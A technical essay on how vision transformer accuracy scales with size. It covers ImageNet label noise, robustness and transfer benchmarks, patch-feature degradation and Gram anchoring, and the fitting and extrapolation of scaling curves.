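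If this model's linear-probe accuracy fell between those of ViT-B and ViT-g, it would look low for the model's total parameter count but high for the number of parameters active per token. In dense models these two counts are nearly equal, because every token uses nearly all of the parameters. The accuracy gained per doubling of parameters in the dense series therefore can't be used to predict a sparse model's accuracy from its total parameter count.

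## Which test sets and tasks still show gains

ViT-22B made only 2% fewer linear-probe errors than ViT-e on the ImageNet validation images. On ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, two sets of harder photographs, it made 10% and 12% fewer. All three comparisons used the same backbones and probes, so the ImageNet curve probably flattens at the top partly because of the test set.

### Wrong labels and several right answers

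Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, some have wrong labels, and a few classes are nearly identical. For example, a model can do little better than guess between "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

Researchers disagree about how common wrong labels are. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) first put them at 6% of the validation images, using an algorithm to flag suspicious labels. Five crowd workers then re-annotated the flagged images, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), a survey of such audits. The algorithm had left 89% of the images unflagged, and experts who checked a sample of these found that about 16% were also mislabelled. That adds 0.89 × 16 = 14 percentage points, for a total of about 20%. The count seems to include images for which both the given label and a model's suggestion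 fit, which is a broad definition of an error.

The most thorough audit so far, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, August 2026), found that about 12% of the original labels are incorrect, 33.3% of the images have more than one valid label, and 3.8% contain no object from any ImageNet class. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) describes an earlier check of 20,000 validation images, which found more than one valid label on only about 20%. The estimates differ partly because annotators keep discovering problems as they work. Volkov and colleagues argue that relabeling can't be completed in one pass because errors and unclear class definitions only become apparent during annotation.

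### How high an ImageNet score can go

If 12% of the labels are wrong, a model that always named the objects correctly would score at most 88%. ViT-22B's linear probe scores 89.5% and the fine-tuned ViT-e scores 90.9%, so some of their answers must be wrong but match ImageNet's incorrect labels. The probe can learn such answers from its 1.28 million training labels, which probably contain many of the same mistakes.

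Images with several valid labels would further lower the score of a model that makes no real mistakes. If a third of the correctly labelled images had exactly two valid labels and the model picked one of the two at random, it would lose another 0.88 × 1/3 × 1/2, or about 15 points, and score about 73%. Models that have learned which label the annotators preferred avoid most of this loss. Consistent with this explanation, Volkov and colleagues report that their corrected labels raise the scores of supervised models by at most 1.2%, but those of language models that accept images by 5% to 6%.

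*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) introduced the best-known set of corrected labels, ReaL (Reassessed Labels). It collected label suggestions from several models for each validation image, and five raters checked the images on which the models and the original label did not all agree. A prediction counts as right if it matches any label the raters accepted. ReaL scores leave out the 6% of images for which the raters accepted none of the suggested labels.

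ReaL shows smaller gains at the top of the size range than the original ImageNet labels do, even though it removes much of the label noise. In the label-supervised series of Djolonga and colleagues, probe accuracy rises by 5.3 points from ViT-B/16 to ViT-22B on the original labels but by only 2.2 points on ReaL. Moving to ReaL adds 4.6 points to the score of ViT-B/16, 2.0 to that of ViT-g and 1.4 to that of ViT-22B, because the smaller models more often gave a valid answer that ImageNet counted as wrong. So a good part of the gain on the original labels, perhaps more than half of the points, reflects better prediction of the annotators' choices rather than better recognition.

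Accuracy on ReaL also seems to have a limit. The best models of 2020 had an error rate of about 9% on it, and ViT-22B's is 9.1%. Raters who reviewed the remaining "mistakes" for the ReaL team judged some of the models' answers correct and others undecidable, although far fewer were correct than among the mistakes on the original labels. The strongest backbones now have nearly the same score on ReaL. For example, DINOv3 trails Perception Encoder by 0.9 points on the original labels, but both score 90.4% on ReaL in tests by Siméoni and colleagues.

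In *When does dough become a bagel?*, experts reviewed the remaining errors of strong models. According to *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), nearly half of these apparent errors were valid alternative labels, and about 40% were errors that human reviewers could readily identify. If 40% of ViT-22B's errors are also clear mistakes, they account for about 4.2 of its 10.5 percentage points of error, and a model that corrected all of them would score about 94%. This is a crude estimate because the shares come from other models. If the 0.25-point gain from ViT-e to ViT-22B came entirely from correcting clear mistakes, it would be about 6% of ViT-e's clear mistakes, compared with 2% of all its errors.

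### ViT-22B on six test sets

Djolonga and colleagues trained probes on ImageNet, then applied them to several other test sets without retraining. This tests whether a classifier still works when the photographs change. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R cover 200 of the ImageNet classes, and ObjectNet covers 113.

| Test set | Contents | ViT-e | ViT-22B | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Original validation images and labels | 89.26 | 89.51 | 2% |
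| ReaL | The same images with corrected labels | 90.74 | 90.94 | 2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure | 82.51 | 83.15 | 4% |
| ObjectNet | Household objects in unusual positions and settings | 71.54 | 74.30 | 10% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that earlier models got wrong | 81.56 | 83.80 | 12% |
| ImageNet-R | Drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions | 94.33 | 94.27 | none |

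ObjectNet is the only one of these sets on which errors still fall at a nearly steady rate as models grow. Each doubling of parameters removed 4.5% of its errors between ViT-g and ViT-e and 4.0% between ViT-e and ViT-22B. Over the same two steps, the rate fell from 9.6% to 5.1% on ImageNet-A and from 3.4% to 0.9% on the original ImageNet labels. The ObjectNet rate is also lower than it was among smaller models, where it was about 10% per doubling from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/16.

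Djolonga and colleagues also tested the same two backbones in three other ways. They translated the predictions of each model's original classifier into ImageNet classes, trained a text network to match the frozen backbone for zero-shot classification, and fine-tuned the whole backbone on ImageNet. These tests are useful because a single probe result could be a fluke, particularly when the two models differ in training length and layer design as well as size. The table gives the share of ViT-e's errors that ViT-22B removed under each method. A minus sign means ViT-22B made more errors.

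| Test set | Linear probe | Original classifier | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2% | 8% | 3% | −1% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 4% | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| ObjectNet | 10% | 7% | 18% | 15% |
| ImageNet-A | 12% | 19% | 18% | 6% |
| ImageNet-R | −1% | 11% | −3% | 10% |

ViT-22B is clearly better on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, whichever method is used to read out the features. The contrast with ImageNet is most striking after fine-tuning, when ViT-22B is slightly worse than ViT-e on ImageNet but makes 15% fewer errors on ObjectNet. ImageNet results alone would not show this benefit of the extra 18 billion parameters.

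On ImageNet-R, ViT-22B cut errors by about a tenth under two of the methods but didn't reduce them under the other two. Linear-probe scores on this set fall by 0.6 points from ViT-g to ViT-G, rise by 2.6 points to ViT-e and then stay level. The lack of improvement from ViT-e to ViT-22B may partly reflect an unusually good score for ViT-e, so it isn't strong evidence that larger models have stopped improving on drawings and sculptures.

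ImageNet-V2 behaves more like ImageNet than like the harder sets, as expected of a replica. All the models score lower on it than on ImageNet, with ViT-22B dropping 6.4 points. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* describes this general drop as still unexplained. Volkov and colleagues found that ImageNet's problems carry over to test sets derived from it, so V2 is not a clean replacement.

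### Label errors in the hard test sets

Choosing images because models fail on them also selects mislabelled images, since a good model's correct answer is marked wrong when the label is wrong. Suppose 6% of the images in a collection are mislabelled, and a model correctly classifies 90% of the rest. Its failures would be the 6% that are mislabelled plus the 9.4% that it misclassified, so 39% of a "hard" set built from these failures would be mislabelled.

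*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% to 44% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of 10,980 difficult images, have a wrong label. The figure depends on whether the estimate corrects for errors by the automated judge. About half of the collection comes from ImageNet, and the paper matched 5,646 images to their originals in the validation set. The ReaL raters had accepted none of the proposed classes for 39% of these, compared with 6% of the whole validation set. A model's accuracy on such a set could stop rising while its features kept improving.

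ImageNet-A was selected in a similar way, so its labels are suspect too, though the problem is probably milder. The zero-shot version of ViT-22B classifies 90.1% of its images correctly, and it had no ImageNet training labels to learn mistakes from, so wrong labels are unlikely to affect much more than a tenth of the set. That error rate still leaves room for the gains in the table, but it would be a serious obstacle to measuring gains in models much better than ViT-22B.

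ObjectNet is a better test, because its creators chose how to photograph the objects instead of collecting images that models got wrong. However, model size is not the only thing that affects accuracy on it. In tests by Siméoni and colleagues, Perception Encoder, with 1.9 billion parameters, reaches 80.2% on ObjectNet and 89.0% on ImageNet-A, against 74.3% and 83.8% for ViT-22B. Perception Encoder used larger images, which matters because DINOv3's ObjectNet accuracy also improves with resolution. EVA-CLIP, with 18 billion parameters and the same larger images, reaches only 71.9% on ObjectNet. The gain from ViT-e to ViT-22B is smaller than the differences that data, training method and resolution can make.

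### Telling species apart

Fine-grained recognition may also show gains, because the classes differ in small details. Djolonga and colleagues trained linear probes on iNaturalist 2017, which has photographs of plants and animals in 5,089 categories. Some categories have many more images than others, which makes the rare ones hard to learn. The researchers trained each probe for 30 epochs at both 224 and 384 pixels.

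ViT-22B was clearly better than the smaller models at both image sizes, and its lead was larger at 224 pixels. Djolonga and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's many parameters help extract detailed information from the images. The dependence on resolution complicates that interpretation a little. At 224 pixels, the markings that separate two species may cover only a few pixels, and a larger model appears to use them better. With more pixels, the smaller models close some of the gap. For species recognition, a larger backbone therefore partly substitutes for a larger image, though it often requires a lot of compute.

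Across model families, larger models are not consistently better at recognizing species. Siméoni and colleagues trained linear probes on the larger iNaturalist 2021 dataset and on Places205, a dataset of scenes.

| Model | Parameters, billions | iNaturalist 2021 | Places205 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 1.0 | 82.7 | 70.5 |
| DINOv2 | 1.1 | 86.1 | 68.2 |
| Perception Encoder | 1.9 | 87.0 | 71.3 |
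| Web-DINO | 6.4 | 74.1 | 69.6 |
| DINOv3 | 6.7 | 89.8 | 70.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | 18 | 83.5 | 71.1 |

Web-DINO has nearly six times as many parameters as DINOv2 but almost twice its error rate on iNaturalist 2021. The two used essentially the same training method, so the most likely cause is DINOv2's selection of ImageNet-like images, many of which show animals and plants. A larger network can't learn to distinguish similar species if its training data includes very few images of them. DINOv3, which is the same size as Web-DINO but was trained for longer and on selected images, makes 60% fewer errors than Web-DINO.

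On Places205, by contrast, all six models score within about 3 points of each other, and Web-DINO beats DINOv2. Ambiguous scene labels may limit every model's accuracy, much as ambiguous labels do on ImageNet, or training on web photographs may already be enough for models to learn scenes well. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

### Tissue slides and chest X-rays

Medical images differ greatly from web photographs, so they help test whether larger models still score higher when the subject changes. Pathology offers one of the few comparisons between frozen models of different sizes. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (Ammeling, Ganz and colleagues, 2026) describes the Virchow models, which were trained with a DINOv2-style method on small tiles cut from microscope slides. The task is to distinguish dividing cells from cells that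 look similar. The number of dividing cells helps doctors judge how aggressive a tumour is. All the scores below come from linear probes on the same test images.

The measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of dividing cells that the model finds with the share of its detections that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Virchow2, a ViT-H, scores 0.804, and the larger Virchow2G, a ViT-G, scores 0.836. The original Virchow, also a ViT-H but trained with an older recipe on a smaller collection of slides, scores 0.787. Increasing the model size added about twice as much as improving the recipe and adding slides. That is a good gain for roughly three times the parameters, but Virchow2G also learned from slightly more tiles (1.9 billion against 1.7 billion), and a single pair of models can't establish a trend.

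Two other pathology studies, both cited by Ammeling and colleagues, show less benefit from larger models. In Breen and colleagues' comparison on ovarian cancer subtypes, the best classifier used H-optimus-0, a ViT-G, but UNI, a ViT-L, did about as well with a quarter of the compute. Neidlinger and colleagues compared 19 models on four kinds of cancer and found that larger and more varied collections of slides generally went with better results, but that architecture and data quality also mattered. Whether a bigger backbone helps in pathology seems to depend on the task, and it may be most likely to help when the task involves the finest details of single cells.

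*Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* compares a linear probe on DINOv3's frozen 7-billion-parameter backbone with fully fine-tuned models of 86 to 89 million parameters. The comparison covers seven datasets with 816,183 chest X-rays in all and uses AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random image with a given finding above a random image without it.

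The frozen model scored below the best fine-tuned model on every dataset, by roughly 4 to 7 points at 224 pixels and typically by 3 to 5 at 512 pixels. Larger images raised its score considerably on some datasets. On VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection, its score rose from 82.8 to 86.8, but the best fine-tuned model still reached 90.5.

This experiment can't isolate the effect of size, because the small models were fine-tuned on X-rays and the large ones were frozen. It does suggest that size alone doesn't make up for a lack of adaptation. DINOv3 learned almost entirely from ordinary photographs, which don't teach a model to detect a faint shadow in a lung. On this evidence, a hospital with labelled X-rays would do better to fine-tune a small model than to use a very large frozen one.

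### Answering questions about images

Answering questions about an image, such as how many chairs are in a room or what value a chart shows, can require much more information than classifying it. Fan and colleagues froze each Web-DINO model, linked it to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model through a small network, and trained that network and the language model to answer questions. They averaged the results over 16 benchmarks in four groups. The group scores below are averages of the published benchmark results.

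| Type of question | 1B backbone | 7B backbone | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 71.1 | 74.4 | 3.3 | 11% |
| Knowledge | 46.1 | 48.3 | 2.2 | 4% |
| Text and charts | 23.3 | 31.4 | 8.1 | 11% |
| Visual detail and space | 55.6 | 61.5 | 5.9 | 13% |
| Average | 49.0 | 53.9 | 4.9 | 10% |

The average rises at every step without slowing, gaining 2.0 points per doubling of parameters from the 1B to the 2B model and 2.7 from the 5B to the 7B model. The knowledge questions improve least, which makes sense because better image features can't supply facts that the language model lacks. The large gain on text and charts is more surprising, since these backbones were trained without captions that could teach them what written words mean. Fan and colleagues suggest that web images contain enough signs, labels and diagrams for a large model to learn the shapes of text from the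 images alone.

Scaling from 1 to 7 billion parameters removes nearly the same share of errors on question answering (9.5%) as on ImageNet (8.5%). The researchers conclude that improvement with size is much less pronounced on classic vision tests than on question answering. That is true in percentage points, with a gain of 4.9 points on questions and 1.3 on ImageNet. But the models start from an error rate of 51% on the questions and 15% on ImageNet, so the contrast comes mostly from measuring gains in points rather than as a share of errors.

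Error rates on the two tests aren't strictly comparable either. Some of the questions are multiple choice, so guessing alone gets some of them right, and many of the remaining errors come from the language model, so no backbone could fix them. Excluding those errors would make the gain from the larger backbone look bigger. Question answering therefore supports the view that image-only features keep improving up to 7 billion parameters, but it doesn't show an improvement that wasn't already visible in the ImageNet probe results.

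When the 7B model processed 8 billion images during training instead of 2 billion, its score on text and charts rose by another 8.0 points, to 39.4, but its score on visual detail and space fell by 2.3 points. Most of that drop came from a benchmark on depth and distance, which involves judging which of two objects is closer. Accuracy on that benchmark fell from 68.6% to 62.1%.

### Segmentation, depth and the loss of local detail

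Depth estimation gives some of the strongest evidence that ViT-22B's features improved in ways that ImageNet accuracy doesn't show. Djolonga and colleagues trained a linear decoder to predict distances in driving scenes. With ViT-22B, 41.2% of points had a predicted distance within about 10% of the true one, up from 33.2% with ViT-e, and the average squared error was 26% lower. With a more powerful decoder, the same error still fell by 12%, so the gain doesn't depend on the decoder being linear.

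The patch features of image-only models give worse results with a linear decoder once the models exceed a certain size. Fan and colleagues tested segmentation on ADE20K and depth estimation on indoor photographs, each with two decoders. The basic decoder uses only the last layer. The richer one combines the last four layers and, for segmentation, also uses larger images at several scales. Higher scores are better for segmentation, and lower error is better for depth.

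| Web-DINO model | Segmentation, basic | Segmentation, richer | Depth error, basic | Depth error, richer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 46.60 | 50.97 | 0.364 | 0.345 |
| 2B | 50.55 | 52.32 | 0.351 | 0.335 |
| 3B | 50.17 | 53.12 | 0.348 | 0.328 |
| 5B | 49.54 | 53.27 | 0.378 | 0.335 |
| 7B | 49.08 | 54.65 | 0.380 | 0.339 |
| 7B, four times the images | 42.14 | 52.55 | 0.491 | 0.376 |

Segmentation performance peaks at 2 billion parameters with the basic decoder but keeps improving up to 7 billion with the richer one. The larger models evidently still hold the local information somewhere in their last few layers, but the final layer deteriorates, and a linear decoder has the most trouble recovering the information there. The depth results partly agree. Both decoders do best at 3 billion parameters, and beyond that the basic decoder's error grows much more. Longer training has a similar but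 stronger effect, raising depth error by 29% with the basic decoder and 11% with the richer one.

Siméoni and colleagues link this kind of damage to unrelated patches becoming more similar during DINOv3's long training run. They found that the patch features also became more like the class token. DINO-style training rewards agreement about both the whole image and single patches, and over a long run the whole-image objective comes to dominate. Each patch's features end up describing the scene and carry less information about the patch itself.

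That helps explain why ImageNet accuracy and segmentation can move in opposite directions. A linear probe for classification needs a good summary of the image, and its accuracy doesn't suffer when the patches repeat that summary. The problem appears only in long training runs of models larger than ViT-L, so it grows with model size and training length, which researchers increase when they scale up. When segmentation accuracy falls as models grow, the decline can be a side effect of the training method.

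The remedy in DINOv3 is Gram anchoring. It takes the features of all P patches in an image, scales each to length one and stacks them into a matrix X. The product X·Xᵀ, called the Gram matrix, then contains the similarity of every pair of patches. The extra loss compares this matrix with the one from an earlier checkpoint, whose patch features were still well separated:

L_Gram = ‖ X_now · X_nowᵀ − X_early · X_earlyᵀ ‖²

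The squared double bars denote the sum of the squared differences over all pairs of patches. If a patch of dog and a patch of grass had a similarity of 0.1 in the early model and 0.6 now, the pair contributes 0.5² = 0.25 each time it appears in the matrix. The loss restricts only the similarities between patches, so the features themselves can still change and the model keeps most of what it has learned since the early checkpoint.

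In the final version, the earlier model processes each image at twice the normal resolution, and the researchers shrink its feature map to the required size, which makes the target smoother. The repair restored patch similarities within 10,000 steps, even though the model had already trained for a million. The table compares results before and after the full phase of 70,000 steps.

| Test | Before | After |
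|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, linear probe | 88.2 | 88.0 |
| ObjectNet | 77.6 | 77.9 |
| ADE20K segmentation | 50.3 | 55.7 |
| Pascal VOC segmentation | 82.2 | 86.7 |
| Indoor depth error | 0.307 | 0.281 |

Anchoring to an earlier checkpoint raised the ADE20K score by 5.4 points without adding parameters, which is more than any difference between neighbouring sizes in the Web-DINO series. The choice of checkpoint matters somewhat. Anchoring to the model at 100,000 or 200,000 steps gave 55.7, while anchoring to the model at a million steps, when it had already degraded, gave 54.9.

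After the last training phase on larger images, DINOv3 scores 55.9 on ADE20K, compared with 42.7 for the similarly sized Web-DINO in the same tests. A model with 7 billion parameters can therefore still learn good patch features. It is harder to tell how much its size contributes, because no team seems to have published results for models of different sizes, each trained from scratch with Gram anchoring. Without those results, we can't separate the benefit of a larger model in the Web-DINO curve from damage that a better training method can repair.

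## Fitting a curve and extrapolating it

Researchers predict a larger backbone's accuracy before training it by fitting a curve to the scores of smaller ones and extending the curve. Simple curves tend to overestimate linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet. A straight line through the scores of ViT-G and ViT-e predicts 89.9% for ViT-22B, which scored 89.5%. That 0.4-point error is larger than ViT-22B's 0.25-point gain over ViT-e.

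### Candidate curves

The simplest curve makes accuracy a straight line in the logarithm of the parameter count N:

accuracy = p + q × log₂ N

Every doubling of parameters adds q points. This can hold only over a limited range, because the line eventually passes 100%. A power law for the error rate E avoids that problem:

E(N) = a × N^(−b)

Each doubling multiplies the error by 2^(−b), so with b = 0.1 it removes about 7% of the errors that are left. The curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and it approaches zero error without reaching it. The third candidate adds an error floor, c:

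E(N) = a × N^(−b) + c

When the curve includes a floor, only the part of the error above it shrinks at a steady rate. Suppose the floor is 8% and every tenfold increase in model size halves the error above it. An error rate of 16% then falls to 12%, 10% and 9% over three such increases. Each step removes a smaller share of the total error (25%, 17%, then 10%), so progress seems to slow even though the part above the floor halves each time.

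In a size series with fixed data and training, the floor c includes every error that extra parameters can't remove, so it may differ from the share of images with bad labels. Better images or longer training could still remove some of these errors.

Zhai and colleagues fitted a fourth form in their 2021 study, with training compute C in place of model size:

E(C) = a × (C + d)^(−b) + c

The constant d bends the curve at the low end. A pure power law gives an infinite error at zero compute, but even a model that always guesses the most common class gets a few images right. With d, the error at C = 0 has the finite value a × d^(−b) + c. For large C, d hardly matters and the curve approaches a power law with a floor of c.

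This form fitted the ImageNet results well, including those of models trained on the public ImageNet-21k. The fit was worse on a dataset of cat and dog breeds, and the researchers suggest that "maybe the models are not ideal or the law is not universal". They fitted the curve only to the best results at each level of compute. Model size and training length both change along it, so we can't use it to isolate the effect of size.

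### Judging a curve by its predictions

A curve that passes close to the known points can still predict new ones badly. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, show this with a ViT-B/16 pretrained on Google's labelled images. They plotted its ten-shot ImageNet error against the number of images processed, and fitted power laws with an error floor to the points up to 500 million images. Curves with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 overlapped almost completely on those points. The curve with an exponent of 0.24 fitted them best, but the one with 0.40 best predicted the error at 1 to 2 billion images.

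The researchers therefore argue for choosing curves by their error on points left out of the fit. They also propose an S-shaped curve:

(E − c) / (E₀ − E)^α = β × x^(−b)

Here x is the number of images processed and E₀ is the error from random guessing. With α = 0, this is the power law with a floor. With a larger α, the curve can start flat near E₀, steepen, and later settle into a power law. They compared it with three older forms on 72 tasks, one for each combination of six networks, four datasets, and 5, 10 or 25 labelled images per class. The S-shaped curve predicted best on more than 70% of the tasks.

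Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, repeated the comparison with a more flexible curve, made of several power laws joined smoothly. With a single join, or break, it is

E(x) = c + a × x^(−b₁) × [1 + (x/k)^(1/f)]^(−b₂ f)

The exponent changes from b₁ well below the break at x = k to b₁ + b₂ well above it, and the constant f sets how gradual the change is. The table gives typical relative errors in predictions for vision transformers on few-shot ImageNet probes. A relative error of 1% means, for example, predicting an error rate of 20.2% when the true rate is 20%.

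| Model and probe | Power law | Power law with floor | S-shaped | One or more breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S/16, ten-shot | 4.7% | 4.7% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| B/16, ten-shot | 4.6% | 4.6% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| S/16, 25-shot | 5.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| B/16, 25-shot | 5.2% | 5.2% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

At an error rate of 25%, a relative error of 4.6% is 1.2 percentage points, and one of 0.6% is 0.14 points. Adding a floor made no difference in three of the four rows, probably because the fit set the floor to zero. The early part of a curve may show no sign of a floor that matters later.

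The broken curve predicted best on 50 of the 72 tasks. But on one task, using a network with no attention layers, its error was 19%, compared with 8% for the plain power law. A curve with more constants can fit noise in the data as well as real bends.

These results are encouraging, but they concern an easier problem than predicting the accuracy of a larger model. Each curve follows one network through training. The 2022 benchmark fitted the first half of the range, so it extrapolated to at most twice as many images, whereas going from ViT-e to ViT-22B means extrapolating to a model 5.5 times as large.

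Caballero and colleagues also tested predictions along the compute curve from Zhai and colleagues' 2021 study. On the ten-shot probe, the 2021 form was off by 1.5% and the broken curve by 0.9%, with overlapping uncertainties. So the 2021 form predicts reasonably well when compute and model size grow together along the best path.

No curve can predict a sharp break that lies far beyond the data. In a small arithmetic experiment, the break came at about 415 training examples, and Caballero and colleagues could predict the rest of the curve only after including runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed points up to about the break.

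Series of models of increasing size have too few points to fit the more flexible curves. A broken curve with one break has six constants, and Google's probe series from ViT-B/16 to ViT-22B has only six scores, so the curve could pass through all of them, leaving none to test it on. A simpler curve is the only practical choice, and its forecast should include a range. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most existing methods give only a single best estimate.

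### Predicting ViT-22B from smaller models

ViT-G and ViT-e are the two models closest in size to ViT-22B, and all three use 14-pixel patches. ViT-G has 1.843 billion parameters and a probe accuracy of 88.98%, and ViT-e has 3.926 billion and 89.26%. The step between them is log₂(3.926/1.843) = 1.09 doublings, which gives a slope of 0.28 / 1.09 = 0.257 points per doubling. ViT-22B is another log₂(21.743/3.926) = 2.47 doublings larger, so the straight line predicts

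89.26 + 0.257 × 2.47 = 89.89%

For the power law, the error falls from 11.02% to 10.74%, so

b = ln(11.02/10.74) / ln(3.926/1.843) = 0.034

predicted error = 10.74 × (21.743/3.926)^(−0.034) = 10.13%

That is a predicted accuracy of 89.87%. The two curves hardly differ because the error changes so little over this range. Djolonga and colleagues measured 89.51%, so both predictions are nearly 0.4 points too high. The predicted gain over ViT-e was slightly more than 0.6 points, and the actual gain was about 40% of that.

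Running the same test on each pair of neighbouring models gives four predictions.

| Fitted on | Predicted model | Straight line | Power law | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16, L/16 | g/14 | 89.01 | 88.65 | 88.51 |
| L/16, g/14 | G/14 | 89.43 | 89.33 | 88.98 |
| g/14, G/14 | e/14 | 89.57 | 89.54 | 89.26 |
| G/14, e/14 | 22B | 89.89 | 89.87 | 89.51 |

All the predictions are too high. The change to smaller patches between L/16 and g/14 partly explains the error in the second row, because it inflates the slope. In the first row, the same change should have made the prediction too low, because ViT-g benefited from smaller patches and neither fitted model did, but the prediction was still slightly too high.

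A least-squares straight line through all five smaller models predicts 92.2% for ViT-22B, and a power law predicts 91.4%. Adding an error floor, which lets the curve flatten, lowers the prediction to 90.1%, with a fitted floor of about 9.2%. This is much more accurate than the other two predictions but less accurate than the straight line through only ViT-G and ViT-e, because distant points can make an extrapolation worse when the curve is bending.

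### A floor, short training or chance

A curve with an error floor can match the last three scores exactly, but this is no evidence for the curve, because one with three constants can pass through almost any three points that flatten out. The curve through ViT-G, ViT-e and ViT-22B has a floor of 10.4%, which would limit probe accuracy to 89.6% at any model size. The crude estimate from expert reviews of model mistakes put the unavoidable error nearer 6%. If that is about right, about 4 points of the fitted floor come from something other than ImageNet's labels.

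Short training is a second explanation. By the earlier estimate, training ViT-22B on as many images as ViT-e would have added 0.1 to 0.3 points, bringing it to between 89.6% and 89.8% and closing between a quarter and four fifths of the gap. Short training is a weaker explanation for ViT-G's shortfall in the second row of the table, because ViT-G processed 20.5 billion images, more than either of the larger models.

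Chance is harder to dismiss than it looks, because extrapolation magnifies small errors. The straight-line prediction can be written as

prediction = 3.26 × (ViT-e score) − 2.26 × (ViT-G score)

If ViT-e's score is 0.1 points too high by luck, the prediction is 0.33 points too high. If repeating the pretraining of any of these models typically changed its score by 0.1 points, chance alone would typically put the prediction about 0.4 points away from the measured score, which is as large as the actual miss. If the typical change were 0.05 points, the miss would be nearly twice as large as expected from chance.

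All four predictions are too high, however, whereas chance alone should make some too low. Most plausibly, the curve really bends, and short training and luck affect how sharply it seems to bend at the end. A straight line or plain power law extended from the two largest models is better read as closer to an upper limit than a central estimate. The data don't determine the height of the floor, or even show that a floor causes the bend.

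### What five Web-DINO models can tell us about a floor

The Web-DINO series is better suited to fitting a curve, because Fan and colleagues trained all five models on the same 2 billion images with the same recipe. A least-squares line through the scores has a slope of 0.48 points per doubling of parameter count using the sizes in the models' names (1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 billion), or 0.53 using sizes computed from their published shapes. Over the 1.8 doublings from 6.4 to 21.7 billion parameters, the difference in slope alone changes the predicted gain by about 0.1 points.

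The next table extends several curves to the size of ViT-22B, using the computed sizes. Each curve has a different exponent, with the other constants fitted by least squares. The typical miss is the root-mean-square distance between the curve and the five scores.

| Curve | Exponent b | Floor | Typical miss, points | Accuracy at 21.7 billion | Limit for an infinitely large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
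| Straight line | – | – | 0.09 | 87.0 | – |
| Power law | 0.05 | 0 | 0.09 | 86.9 | 100 |
| With floor | 0.2 | 10.8 | 0.08 | 86.7 | 89.2 |
| With floor | 0.5 | 13.0 | 0.07 | 86.4 | 87.0 |
| With floor | 1.0 | 13.8 | 0.10 | 86.1 | 86.2 |

All five curves miss the scores by 0.1 points or less on average, so the data give almost no reason to prefer one. The floor could be anywhere from zero to nearly 14%. A steeper exponent goes with a higher floor, and the two changes nearly cancel over a sixfold range of sizes. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai found the same ambiguity in their ViT-B/16 curve.

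For a model of 21.7 billion parameters, the curves' predictions span 0.9 points, which may be precise enough for some purposes. The curves diverge at larger sizes, and their limits differ by almost 14 points.

Most of the support for a floor comes from the 3B model, whose unusually high score may be luck. The fitted floors also apply only to one training length. When Fan and colleagues trained the 7B model on four times as many images, it scored 86.52%, which is above the 86.2% limit in the last row. Image-only training can therefore exceed that limit without a larger model.

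OpenCLIP's probe errors also fall along a straight line on logarithmic axes, with no visible floor. Cherti and colleagues extended a similar line, also without a floor, for zero-shot accuracy and predicted 81.9% for a ViT-G trained on 68 billion image-text pairs. They note that "extrapolation has its limits", because earlier studies had found saturation at both ends of the range, and they consider predictions safer when they are close to the measured scales.

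### Sampling error on 50,000 images

Another set of 50,000 similar photographs would give each model a slightly different score. For an accuracy p measured on n images, the standard error, or typical size of this chance variation, is

√[p × (1 − p) / n]

With p = 0.895 and n = 50,000, the standard error of a model's accuracy is 0.14 points. If two models were tested on separate sets of images, the standard error of the gap between them would be √2 times as large, or 0.19 points. The gap would then have to be nearly 0.4 points to exceed two standard errors, a common threshold for calling a difference real. The gaps between ViT-G and ViT-e and between ViT-e and ViT-22B would both be smaller than that.

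But both models in a comparison classify the same photographs. If a set happens to contain many difficult ones, both scores fall and the gap barely changes. Only the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gap. If there are m such images, the standard error of the gap is approximately

√m / n

With m = 2,000, as assumed earlier, it is 0.09 points, which is less than half the figure for separate test sets.

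Researchers could easily report m, but the Google and Web-DINO papers give only total scores. Those scores are still enough to calculate how similar the two models' mistakes must be for a step to count as real. A gain of k images exceeds two standard errors if m is less than k²/4. The fewer images the models disagree on, the more errors they must share. The last column gives the share of the larger model's errors that the smaller one must also make for the gain to exceed two standard errors. A dash means that the gain does so even if the two models' errors are unrelated.

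| Step | Gain, points | Gain, images | Largest m | Shared errors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-g to ViT-G | 0.47 | 235 | 13,806 | – |
| ViT-G to ViT-e | 0.28 | 140 | 4,900 | 56% |
| ViT-e to ViT-22B | 0.25 | 125 | 3,906 | 64% |
| Web-DINO 1B to 2B | 0.46 | 230 | 13,225 | – |
| Web-DINO 2B to 3B | 0.50 | 250 | 15,625 | – |
| Web-DINO 3B to 5B | 0.18 | 90 | 2,025 | 86% |
| Web-DINO 5B to 7B | 0.16 | 80 | 1,600 | 89% |

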